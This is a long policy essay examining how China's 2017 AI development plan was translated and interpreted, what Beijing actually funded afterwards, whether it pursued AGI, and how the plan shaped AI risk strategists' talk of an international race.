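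The drafters used 主要 in two other places. Part I describes what 世界主要发达国家 were doing about AI, which both English versions translate as "the world's major developed countries". In the goals for 2025, AI is to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which both translate as "the main driving force". DigiChina's translators therefore translated the same word as "major", "main" and, for the 2030 goal, "primary", the strongest of the three. Kania also varied her translation, writing "a primary driver" for the 2025 phrase and "the world's premier" centre for the 2030 one. NEDO's Japanese translators wrote 主な each time. Japanese, like Chinese, has no articles, so their version is as ambiguous as the original.

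Each of these parallels supports a different translation. The phrase about developed countries begins with the same four characters as the 2030 goal, 世界主要, and refers to a group. The phrase about a driving force follows the same verb, 成为 ("become"), and seems to refer to one chief cause. The first parallel is a little closer because, like the goal, it ranks things worldwide. "One of the world's main AI innovation centres" is therefore slightly more likely to be right, although "the world's main" is also defensible. "Premier" is harder to defend because it also suggests the centre is the best.

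### A world-leading level overall

Even on a modest reading of the clause about the innovation centre, the goal as a whole is still ambitious, because in the clause before it China promises to reach a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications. The meaning of that earlier clause hardly depends on whether a translator uses "a" or "the".

Both full English translations omit 总体 ("overall") from this clause. The word would let officials claim that China leads overall even if it were still behind in chips, for example. NEDO's translators kept it. A summary by China Justice Observer (2017), a website about Chinese law, also keeps it, saying that China's AI "will generally be world-leading" by 2030, but omits the innovation centre, so a reader who knew the plan only from that summary would not know that "primary" is disputed.

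The Foundation for Law and International Affairs understated the plan's industrial goal for 2030 in its translation. It wrote that the competitiveness of China's AI industry should reach "the international advanced level", but the Chinese is 国际领先水平, "internationally leading level". The plan sets 先进 ("advanced") as the standard for 2020 and 领先 ("leading") as the standard for 2030, so moving from one to the other is a large part of what China was supposed to achieve in those ten years.

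"World-leading" does not have to mean first, in Chinese or in English. The drafters wanted several world-leading AI companies by 2020 and a number of world-leading research and training bases by 2030, which could not all be first. They also wrote, at the start of the section on research, that China's AI science and technology should 跻身世界前列, roughly "join the front ranks of the world". The verb 跻身 means to rise into an existing group.

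The order of the steps, however, suggests a more ambitious goal. The plan's target for 2020 was to keep up, so its target for 2030 must mean more than that. China could hardly claim to have met it without at least matching the United States across most of AI. Those who see a bid for primacy therefore have good evidence in this clause, even without the word "primary". But two countries can both be at a world-leading level, so the clause does not require the United States to fall behind.

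The same readers can also cite the phrase "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology. The image is military, but images of high ground are common in the plan. The drafters told local governments to build "innovation high ground" (创新高地) and wanted China to become a "high ground" for talent, which DigiChina's translators rendered without the image as a "top talent base". Still, 制高点 is stronger than 高地 because it means a height from which one controls the surrounding land. In the list of goals for 2030, it comes directly after the much milder aim of having "important impact" on international AI research.

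### A phrase in Box 1

The phrase about general AI is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. It comes in Box 1, which lists research topics under the eight fields of basic theory, at the end of the first item, on big-data intelligence. Four other topics precede it:

- methods that combine learning from data with guidance from existing knowledge
- cognitive computing centred on language and images
- deep reasoning and creative AI
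- decision-making with incomplete information

DigiChina's version is "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The second "data" should be "mathematical" (数学), which the translators seem to have confused with the similar word for "data" (数据). The Foundation's translators wrote "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory", and Johnson's translation in his Jamestown article is almost identical. Most foreign readers relied on DigiChina's English, so they would not have noticed that the plan might mention AGI.

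Chinese is written without spaces, so nothing on the page shows whether 通用 ("general" or "common") belongs with "artificial intelligence" or with "mathematical models". The phrase has at least three possible meanings:

1. mathematical models and theories of AGI
2. mathematical models and theories of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task
3. general mathematical models and theories for AI as a field

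DigiChina's translators apparently had the third meaning in mind. The word order counts slightly against that reading. In the item on swarm intelligence in the same box, the drafters wrote 群体智能通用计算范式与模型, "general computing paradigms and models for swarm intelligence", with 通用 ("general") after the name of the field. If they had wanted general models for AI, they could have used the same order and written 人工智能通用数学模型. But several hundred experts helped with the plan, and different people may have written the two items.

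The first two meanings are harder to separate. The drafters used 通用 five more times, each time to mean "common" or "general-purpose", when describing the swarm-intelligence models, a hybrid computing architecture, software, high-end chips, and technical standards for military and civilian users. This makes "general-purpose AI" a natural translation, but it does not rule out AGI, because the usual Chinese term for AGI consists of the same two words. An English report could likewise mention both general-purpose chips and artificial general intelligence.

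The Japanese translation doesn't settle the meaning either. NEDO's translators wrote 汎用人工知能, the usual Japanese term for AGI, but they also used 汎用 for ordinary general-purpose software. In an interview published by CSET, Hannas and Chang listed confusion over the Chinese term for AGI first among common misconceptions about China's pursuit of it. They are among the best-known proponents of the view that China is seeking AGI, so people on both sides of that debate recognize the confusion.

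### What the placement implies

Johnson wrote that the phrase in Box 1 and a later one about generalisation had made generalisable intelligence "a core research target and policy horizon". Their place in the plan suggests a less definite aim. The item begins with the verb 研究, "research", and its subject is models and theories. Even if the phrase refers to AGI, the drafters were asking scientists to study the mathematics of AGI, not to build it. They gave no date for the work and named no organisation to do it.

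The phrase also does not reappear where one might expect it. The main text on big-data intelligence, a little before the box, mentions unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data), reasoning, and models centred on understanding natural language. Neither that passage nor the goals in Part II mention general AI. The goals for 2030 call for breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Big-data intelligence, the field the disputed phrase belongs to, appears only in the goals for 2020.

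The drafters put big-data intelligence first among the theories they assigned to the new mega-project, the "1" in "1 + N", so a scientist who wanted to work on general AI could have cited Box 1 in an application for state funds. The phrase is therefore worth taking seriously as research policy, though it falls far short of a national commitment to create AGI.

Johnson's remark that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet name AGI is puzzling, but it makes sense if he meant that officials had not yet named it as an objective. The plan's goals support this interpretation.

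### The article that denied an AGI goal

The dispute resumed in 2026, when the same Chinese term appeared in China's 15th Five-Year Plan and a LessWrong member started a thread titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and linked to an article whose title says building AGI was not a goal of the 2017 plan. According to the commenter, the article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation than AGI. The commenter found this compelling, and added that even the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not inherently mean AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

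Later in the thread, the same commenter was less sure and called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous". Judging from the article, the commenter thought it could refer to something like AGI, but that its meaning depended heavily on context. The commenter would hesitate to draw a conclusion from a machine translation alone.

The claim in the article's title is easier to defend than the article's preferred translation. Whether the plan had a *goal* of building AGI depends mainly on Part II, where the State Council set out its goals, and AGI is not among them. A reader can therefore agree with the title even if Johnson's translation is correct and the drafters meant AGI in Box 1.

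### Other passages about human-level abilities

Stronger evidence for an interest in AGI comes from passages that do not contain the disputed term. In its main text on advanced machine learning, the Plan calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), the other phrase that Johnson cited. In machine learning, a system generalises when it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Even a narrow system, such as a face-recognition program, must do this with each new photograph. The word "strong" may point to something broader, such as carrying a skill over to a different kind of task, but the Plan does not explain it. The Foundation's version leaves out generalisation, so its readers would have seen the possible reference to AGI in Box 1 but not this passage.

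The passages on brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) are more suggestive of general AI. The plan's goals for 2030 include breakthroughs in this field, and its section on chips calls for brain-inspired systems capable of "intelligence growth" and common-sense reasoning. Common sense is one of the abilities that separate people from narrow programs. But the same passage also calls for high energy efficiency, which chips that imitate neurons can provide. DigiChina's translation makes the field sound closer to AGI in one place, the opening paragraph of Part I, where it translates the ordinary Chinese term for brain-inspired intelligence as "human-like intelligence".

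The drafters also wanted "superhuman sensing" (超人感知), which the Foundation's translators translated as "superman perception". This is a narrow ability. An infrared camera already detects things the human eye can't see, without being generally intelligent.

The plan calls for research on hybrid enhanced intelligence, which combines people and machines. In DigiChina's translation, the aim is a system in which "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels" (学习与思考接近或超过人类智能水平). The research was to "realise" (实现) such a system, a stronger verb than the one in Box 1. No other sentence in the plan sets human intelligence as a standard for learning and thinking in general.

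The usual objection is that the system includes a person. Box 1 lists hybrid intelligence that keeps "the human in the loop" first among the topics for this field. A doctor using good diagnostic software may do better than a doctor alone, although the software could not run a clinic. On this view, a hybrid system could exceed the human level even if no machine came close to that level on its own.

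The word "approach" (接近) weakens this objection. A team that includes a person should already think at about a human level, so it would be odd to set that as a goal to approach. The drafters may have been comparing the machine's own contribution with a person's. The topics in Box 1 fit this reading, since they include intuitive reasoning by machines and models of associative memory, in which one idea calls up another. Foreign readers who believed that some of the drafters hoped for human-level AI would have had a better case starting from this sentence than from the one about mathematical models.

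It is still a single sentence about one of eight fields. The goals in Part II include a "major breakthrough" in hybrid intelligence by 2030 but do not repeat the standard of matching human intelligence. The plan's wording is therefore compatible with some of its scientists wanting AGI while the officials who approved it wanted more useful software. Finding out whether the state took up the scientists' more ambitious aims requires looking at the programmes it funded afterwards.

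## What China did after 2017

If the State Council was seeking primacy in 2017, it would probably have outspent the United States on AI research and put the money into chips and basic theory, where the United States was ahead. If it was practising industrial policy, the money would probably have gone to many provinces and products, with targets for output and adoption and a fair amount of waste. A drive for AGI would have needed a dedicated programme with its own budget and some measure of progress towards general abilities. The central government would probably also have named AGI as the aim fairly soon, because Beijing relies on published documents to tell ministries and provinces what it wants.

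A chip fund fits all of these expectations, and a government can subsidise delivery robots while also paying for frontier research. Military spending is mostly secret. Total spending is therefore less useful for judging which expectation was right than the details of who received the money, what they were supposed to do with it, and what officials counted as success.

### Research money

In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force estimated that spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not claim that this was government money or research money, and her method is not public. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's AI research budget of about $4 billion.

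Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper, made a more careful estimate for 2018. China does not publish a total for AI research, so they worked out what share of known research spending might be for AI:

1. The finance ministry's accounts showed 64.9 billion RMB for basic research and 371.8 billion RMB for applied research and development.
2. For basic research, they looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search suggested that 3.1 per cent of the money went to AI. The foundation's own statistics gave 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. They used a range of 1 to 3 per cent.
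3. For applied work, they read the calls for proposals of the National Key R&D Programmes, which described 594 sub-projects. By a strict standard 22 of these concerned AI, and by a generous one 85. They settled on 3 to 10 per cent of the money.
4. For defence, they started from 308.8 billion RMB of science spending that the ministry had not explained. They supposed that it was military, that about 60 per cent of it was for research, and that 1 to 10 per cent of that research concerned AI.

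The total came to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion, with "very low certainty". Acharya and Arnold asked readers to use only the order of magnitude, which was a few billion dollars, or at most closer to ten billion. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year.

Even the lower figure is not a true minimum, because it treats all the unexplained spending as military, which they considered highly unlikely. But defence makes up only about $300 million of that figure, so a different assumption would not change the general picture. A bigger weakness is that the estimate extrapolates from two programmes to all Chinese research.

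For fiscal year 2020, the US government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion on AI research at the Pentagon. The estimate for China is of the same order, so the Chinese government was probably not far outspending the United States a year after the plan. Acharya and Arnold also found that only a small fraction of China's spending went to basic research, though the State Council had listed it first among the plan's tasks. Both findings fit industrial policy better than an all-out effort to win.

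Colvin, Liu and colleagues, at a research institute that advises the US government on science policy, used a stricter test in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (2020). They counted only projects that met the definition American agencies use for their own AI budgets. In the National Key R&D Programmes, they found 61 projects with AI-related words in their descriptions, but only 11 qualified. Many of the others had little or nothing to do with AI. Across three civilian funding programmes, they identified $138 million in AI R&D spending for 2018.

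They presented this as a lower bound and declined to estimate a national total, because the two programmes with usable data covered only about a tenth of China's civilian research spending. That decision accounts for most of the gap between $138 million and several billion. For the same three programmes, Colvin and colleagues put CSET's figure at $211 million to $452 million, so the two teams' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.3.

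Colvin and colleagues also explained where the larger numbers came from. The city of Tianjin had announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and some writers compared it with what the US government spent on AI research. But the fund was not an annual sum, did not come from the central government and was not specifically for research, and Tianjin had not necessarily spent any of it.

A later CSET study, reported by the South China Morning Post, examined more than 18,300 contracts awarded by the Chinese armed forces and found that they could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. That supports the rivalry reading, though buying equipment is not the same as research. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach up to $98 billion in 2025, of which the government would supply up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion).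 The forecast covers investment in facilities and equipment, so it does not show that research spending had risen tenfold since 2018.

### The national AI research project

In 2018 the science ministry (MOST) called for proposals for the new mega-project, the "1" in the plan's "1 + N" programme. According to Colvin and colleagues, the budget was 870 million RMB ($131 million) for 16 research tasks, and projects of this type run for three to five years. Divided evenly, that is about $8 million per task. One development zone in Nanjing had put more than nine times the mega-project's budget into its AI venture fund.

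Universities and government institutes led all but two of the projects supported in the first round. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, MOST's "national team", were instead to run open innovation platforms in their own fields. This division of labour is sensible, but it left the state's own frontier project with little money by industry standards.

None of the task titles mentions general AI or brain-inspired intelligence, which is also relevant to the AGI reading of the plan. The closest is an engine for learning "generalizable" knowledge, but only about particular domains. MOST took at least two of the titles almost directly from research topics in Box 1 of the plan: decision-making with incomplete information, and hybrid intelligence with a person in the loop. Others concerned new neural network models, causal reasoning, swarm behaviour, unmanned systems and chips.

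Titles are incomplete evidence, since a scientist interested in AGI could have applied under the heading of new neural network models, and this was only the first round. Still, a year after the plan, officials had to choose which of its many topics to fund, and they did not choose the mathematics of general AI.

### The venture funds

Far more money reached AI through government venture capital funds, which buy stakes in companies. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, puts their investment in strategic industries at $912 billion over about a decade. About 23 per cent of this, or $210 billion, went to AI-related firms. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, estimates the amount at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023.

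Either sum would be far larger than the research budget, but both depend on what counts as an AI firm. The SCCEI brief refers to 1.4 million "AI-related firms" in one place and just over 9,000 AI firms in another. The larger count must include many companies that only use AI or sell something related to it.

The brief summarises *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which found that government funds were more spread out across China than private ones. The brief adds that government funds were over-represented in poorer provinces, partly because local funds often have to invest locally. Government funds also backed firms with weaker early results. These firms then grew faster than the ones private investors had chosen, but still produced less software in total. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71 per cent had the government's first,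 and private investors seem to have taken this as a good sign.

China's government sent so much of its money to weaker firms in poorer provinces that it seems to have wanted growth in every region more than a quick win over the United States. The spending could still raise national capability if it reaches good companies that private investors overlook, but the brief concludes that it is unclear whether the innovation has been worth the cost.

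The plan's effect on the funds is hard to see. The rapid growth in their number began before 2017, and after 2018 the pace fell by half, to 115 new funds a year. The brief attributes the drop to a slower economy and stricter rules. The plan could still have had an influence by redirecting existing funds.

Announced sums also overstate what the funds invest. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* counts 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of commitments across all sectors over two decades. But Acharya and Arnold noted in 2019 that such funds had raised no more than a third of their targets, and that most invest over periods of up to ten years. Some managers preferred established companies or industrial parks to risky start-ups. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds had put at most $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and probably less.

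The central government has since become a more direct investor. In January 2025 it set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for early-stage projects, guided by the industry and finance ministries, according to *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (Cao, 2025). China Daily (2025) reported that in August Zhang Kailin, an official at the NDRC, the economic planning body, promised support from the central budget and local government bonds, as well as more "AI vouchers", which help companies pay for computing power. Vouchers are a typical tool of industrial policy because they lower the price of AI for anyone who wants to use it.

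### Targets and results

China appears to have passed the plan's industrial targets. The State Council had aimed for a core AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In December 2025 CAICT, a state research institute, expected the industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). By that estimate, the industry was three times the 2025 target and had met the 2030 target five years early.

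Ding used a market estimate of about 15 billion RMB for 2017. To reach 1.2 trillion by 2025, the industry would have had to grow eightyfold in eight years, or about 73 per cent a year. Chinese AI did grow quickly, but the two figures almost certainly count different things, so the growth between them should not be taken literally.

The State Council never defined the core AI industry, so an analyst can put its size above or below the 2020 target of 150 billion RMB by changing the list of companies. The total can also rise without any new technology, for example if statisticians reclassify a camera or robot maker as an AI company. The targets are therefore poor evidence of how well the plan worked, though they show that its drafters measured success in sales.

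The industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020 is easier to check. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) translates the full list of targets. Face recognition systems were to identify people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time in complex, moving scenes. Translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85 per cent accurate. Chips for data centres were to reach 128 trillion calculations a second and meet an energy efficiency target. Smart televisions were to make up more than 90 per cent of the market.

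Every product on that list has a narrow purpose. The ministry wrote its action plan expressly to implement the State Council's plan, and did so within five months, so the document is some of the best evidence of how officials understood their instructions. They read them as a list of things to manufacture. The inclusion of smart televisions also suggests how broadly officials could define "AI industry" once they had numerical targets to meet.

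The plan's less commercial goal for 2025, to have some technologies and applications at a world-leading level, was easier to meet because "some" can mean very few. China has a good claim to have met it. It accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. In its summary of the 2026 AI Index, Quartz reported that China also led the world in AI publications, share of citations and patent grants. China already published the most AI papers in 2018, but it ranked only 34th for citations adjusted for differences between fields. Share of all citations is a different measure that favours large countries, so the two rankings do not show exactly how much quality has improved.

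### The gap between Chinese and American models

AI risk strategists care more about the most powerful general models than about robots or patents. In May 2023 the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly drew level with American models with its R1 model. The lead has changed hands several times since then, and in March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 points.

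These figures are from one month, and companies in both countries have released new models since then. Models with similar test scores can also differ more widely in the work they can do. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies produced 30. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money. Even so, the gap had become much smaller than a reader of Ding's 2018 index or his 2019 testimony would have expected.

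The plan was only partly responsible for these models, because the technology behind them came from elsewhere. In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton traced that technology to Google, which invented the transformer (the design most language models use), and to OpenAI, whose researchers showed what it could do. The State Council's drafters finished the plan before the first GPT model appeared, and they hoped for breakthroughs by 2030 in other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired and swarm intelligence.

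DeepSeek's success is hard to credit to the state. A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, founded and financed the company, which was not among the four firms that the Ministry of Science and Technology picked in 2017. Alibaba was one of the four and also makes strong models, but it was already rich and investing in AI when it was picked. The measured gap narrowed mostly after May 2023, nearly six years after the plan, when ChatGPT had given every large technology company a reason to build a language model.

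The plan probably helped in slower ways. It called for AI departments at universities, and a student who entered one in 2018 could have been working on language models by 2023. Local governments bought from AI companies, and state funds took early risks that private investors then shared. Nobody can say how much smaller China's AI industry would have been without the plan, because the same companies, engineers and market would still have existed. Progress since 2017 therefore shows that China could compete, but it is weak evidence about whether the State Council had planned for this kind of competition.

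### What the central government has said about general AI

Since 2017 general AI has appeared in central policy only occasionally and briefly.

| Date | Statement | What it contains on general AI | Space given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tan Tieniu's lecture to legislators | An "inevitable trend", still at its starting stage | 2 of 28 numbered points, and passing remarks |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | Does not use the term | None |
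| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Officials should attach importance to its development | One sentence |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping to the Politburo | No explicit mention | None |
| August 2025 | AI+ policy | No mention in the passages Johnson quoted | None in those passages |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Explore paths to it | Less than half a sentence in about 140 pages |

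The earliest and longest discussion of general AI came from a scientist. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) surveyed the whole field of AI for the standing committee of China's legislature. He equated general AI with "strong AI", used the human brain as his example of general intelligence, and called human-level ability in machines the field's "grand ultimate goal". He also pointed out that the American government's 2016 research plan had emphasised general AI and that DeepMind and Microsoft were working on it.

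But Tan warned the legislators against expecting it soon. He said that unrealistic goals had caused earlier slumps in AI, and that researchers should set reasonable goals in stages. He complained that after AlphaGo's victory some local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into the industry. His recommendations covered original research, chips and software, training, law and cooperation with poorer countries. He did not propose a national AGI programme. He also told the legislators that, according to an Oxford report, China had about half the AI capability of the United States, a figure that comes from Ding's index.

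In October 2018, Xi held a study session on AI with the Politburo. Johnson quoted him as calling AI a strategic lever for winning "the initiative in global scientific and technological competition". Xi urged scientists to enter unexplored territory and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. In the same passage, he described AI as a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. The speech is good evidence for the rivalry reading, and Xi was much more senior than the plan's drafters. Johnson argued that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. But a leader can want disruptive breakthroughs in computer vision or chips without seeking AGI.

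The Politburo used the term "general AI" on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In one sentence of the official summary of a meeting about the economy, it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The sentence came in a passage on industry, just after electric cars and charging points, which suggests that the leaders saw general AI as a promising new industry. This is stronger evidence of high-level interest than either of Xi's study sessions, yet Johnson left it out of his chronology.

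Xi spoke about AI again in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, telling the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He wanted progress in basic theory, a self-reliant system of chips and software, and companies to lead in integrating AI with industry. Johnson called the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, since Xi had still not mentioned AGI by name, although the Politburo had done so two years earlier.

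The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 covers AI agents, scientific models, "AI-native enterprises" and a society in which people and machines work side by side, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Some of this depends on quite general models. But the policy is best known for its numerical target for 2030, which is about how widely people use devices and agents, and China could meet it with models no better than those of 2025.

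The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains the clearest statement of a national aim, a short phrase about exploring paths to general AI. A five-year plan has more authority than the State Council's 2017 document, and provincial leaders' chances of promotion usually depend partly on its priorities, so even a short phrase can attract money. The wording resembles that of the Beijing city government's 2023 measures, which supports the argument of Hannas and colleagues that China often tries out a policy locally before making it national. However, officials use "explore" when they have not settled on a method or a date.

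### Whether Beijing wants AGI now

Analysts who think Beijing puts applications first can point to how much more space applications take up in all these documents. One of the plainest Chinese statements of this view is *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University who often meets officials from the NDRC and other ministries. Di compared the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. He wrote that Americans expect language models to reach a sudden enlightenment and become godlike. He likened the Chinese approach to that of an experienced craftsman who improves his work in one field after another.

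Di wrote that Chinese companies were putting AI into mines, ports, hospitals and workshops, where customers paid for it directly. He described visiting MegaRobo, a robotics company whose automated laboratories run experiments around the clock for drug and chip makers. He thought that the singularity, when machines would surpass human abilities, might never arrive and that America's AI bubble would burst within about five years.

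Di made an exception for companies such as DeepSeek, which he said were following their American counterparts into general-purpose AI but releasing their models openly. He thought this openness would deny American companies the monopoly they wanted. He also urged China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He doubted that AGI was coming but still saw China and the United States competing for customers and data. An application-first policy therefore doesn't prove that Beijing has given up on rivalry.

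Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, introduced the English translation of the essay. She agreed that China's leaders "so far" seemed to favour the pragmatic approach, but thought Di had paid too little attention to Xi's "messianic" belief that AI could solve the country's problems. She also warned that China might have an AI bubble of its own, in an economy that tolerates low profits.

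Premier Li Qiang's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2025 fits the same view. Geopolitechs (2025) translated it together with the Chinese government's 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Li promoted AI+ and offered to share Chinese technology with poorer countries. Neither text sets a goal of building AGI. Both were for a foreign audience, though, and a government that wanted to reach AGI first would have had little reason to announce it there.

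Johnson replies that the Party wants both applications and AGI, so evidence that it wants applications does not count against its wanting AGI. He also quotes Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, who said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. If Chinese companies pursue AGI and the state gives them computing centres and funds, it may matter little in practice whether officials call it a national goal.

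If spending on applications is compatible with both views, a list of factory projects does not show that the state is indifferent to AGI, but it does not support Johnson's view either. He needs evidence that the state does something for AGI that it would not do for ordinary software, such as setting targets for general ability or reserving computing power to pursue it. The central documents contain targets for adoption and output. Wu's statement shows only what Alibaba wants, or what it wants investors to hear.

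A secret programme to build general AI is possible, especially in the armed forces. It would lack the published targets and local competition that Beijing usually uses to mobilise the country, and it would need many of the same scarce chips and engineers as China's AI companies. Public evidence up to 2026 suggests that Beijing has become seriously interested in general AI but organises its policy around using AI widely.

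### Reading 2017 backwards

Johnson argued for more continuity than this. He took Xi's phrase "new generation AI" to include the 2017 plan's references to general AI and strong generalisation, so he thought Xi was renewing an old objective each time he used it. But the phrase had become the standard name for the whole policy, which also covered smart fisheries and parcel sorting, so its repetition cannot show which parts of the plan the leaders cared about.

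Later documents are better evidence about 2017 if they were written soon afterwards, by people who took part in the plan, and have no other explanation. By this standard, the statements of 2023 to 2026 are weak evidence. ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed what governments thought possible, so even a Politburo with no earlier interest in AGI would have had reason to mention it after 2022. Nor does the AI+ policy prove that the drafters of 2017 cared only about applications.

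The documents from the first eighteen months are more informative. The industry ministry listed narrow products, and MOST divided a modest budget among 16 research tasks, none of them named for general AI. The best evidence on the other side is Tan's lecture, which shows that a leading scientist was using "general AI" to mean strong AI by 2018. This makes it more plausible that whoever wrote the disputed phrase in Box 1 meant AGI. But Tan presented strong AI to the legislators as a distant scientific ambition and reminded them that setting goals too high had already caused several collapses in the field.

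## How far the plan led AI risk strategists to see a contest between states

In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled an AI race without specifying who the competing teams were. Five years later, researchers at the same Oxford institute were asking how much it would matter whether the leader in AI was American or Chinese. The State Council published its plan between those dates, but other events of the same years could also explain the change. Vladimir Putin linked AI to ruling the world, the United States and China began a trade war, and scholars of international relations began studying AI risk. Some AI risk strategists also wrote about races between countries without mentioning the plan.

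### Three weeks after the release

On 10 August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the safe development of new technologies, held a workshop in San Francisco on when AGI might arrive and how policy should respond. The 22 participants included researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI and Google Brain. The LessWrong thread on the plan appeared the same day. Putin's remark came about three weeks later, and the tariffs later still, so the workshop is a rare chance to see what strategists thought when the plan was new and before some of the other causes appeared.

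*Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) reported on the discussion that November. One of Duettmann's three risk scenarios was about cooperation between great powers. She named the United States with its like-minded allies, and "Asian actors, especially China", as powers that had to coordinate on the way to AGI. She did not mention the plan. No participant came from an organisation that specialised in China, and her main comment on the country itself was that its companies were less open about their research than American ones.

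The participants spent more effort on whether the world would be safer with one leading AI developer or several. A single leader with a large margin could slow down for safety, but others would have a strong reason to threaten it before it finished. With several developers, no developer would have too much power, but each could gain by breaking an agreement. If each also expected any military advantage to be brief, it would be tempted to attack while it had one. One suggestion was a self-executing contract that would publish a country's secrets if that country cheated, although the participants worried about hackers and compared the idea to Cold War doomsday devices. These arguments apply to any group of powerful rivals, whether or not one of them has announced a goal for 2030.

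Duettmann also explained why people working on AI safety had become more interested in strategy. Some believed that much of the technical work could only happen shortly before AGI arrived, because it would depend on the kind of system being built. Developers would then need time for that work, and they might not have any if they were competing with rivals.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a similar argument in a talk at EA Global: Boston, a 2017 conference for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. He raised the conjecture that developers could align an AI system with human values fairly easily if they had enough time to test the final version, but almost certainly could not if they were in a hurry. If so, relations between competitors would matter as much as the engineering. He quoted the head of DeepMind on the danger of a "race to the finish",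 and added that this was a race between countries as well as companies. He gave China as an example of a country that wanted its own AI champions, saying it was "certainly in the business of doing this". He did not mention the plan, and may have spoken before it came out, since the published transcript gives no month.

Dafoe's training probably influenced what he looked for. He studied the causes of war, and he opened the talk with statistics showing that a few wars account for most battle deaths. In July 2018 Zwetsloot (2018) circulated a reading list on AI and international security that covered bargaining, signalling, deterrence and the verification of agreements. These are tools for analysing governments, and researchers who applied them to AI would have been inclined to look for competing states whatever Beijing had published.

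### How strategists cited the plan

At the end of Foresight's 2017 workshop, participants listed coordination among great powers as a useful subject for a future meeting. In a later survey, 72 per cent of respondents chose coordination as the theme for 2018. The 2018 meeting had 51 participants, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the Future of Humanity Institute. Ding took part remotely, and Joe McReynolds of the Jamestown Foundation, who had edited a book on China's military strategy, also participated.

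Duettmann, Afanasjeva and eight colleagues, including Ding, used the plan for three different purposes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, their report on that meeting. They listed it among the AI strategies of nine countries, as evidence that governments in general were taking an interest. They also included it in a list of governments that had shown concern about ethics, quoting its call for laws and ethical frameworks, and then warned that governments often break their promises. In a table comparing China with the United States, they used the plan to show the size of China's ambition.

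Other strategists varied just as much in how they treated it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discussed the dangers of talking about a race at all. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the whole field. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) opened with a summary of the plan.

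| Source | Does it refer to the plan? | Version | What the reference supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duettmann, November 2017 | No | None | Nothing |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, written November 2017 | The abstract refers to China's goals for "global leadership in AI" but does not name the plan | None in the abstract | Talk of a race reflects some real changes |
| Ding, March 2018 | Yes, throughout | Directs readers to DigiChina's translation | Corrections to common beliefs about China |
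| Duettmann and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, in the chapter on governments | Foundation for Law and International Affairs; China Copyright and Media, a translation website | Growing state interest, concern about ethics, ambition |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | Not in the chapters on economics and security | None in those chapters | Nothing in those chapters |
| Future of Life Institute, August 2019 | Yes, at the start | Not named; uses the word "premier" | Background to a discussion of race stories |

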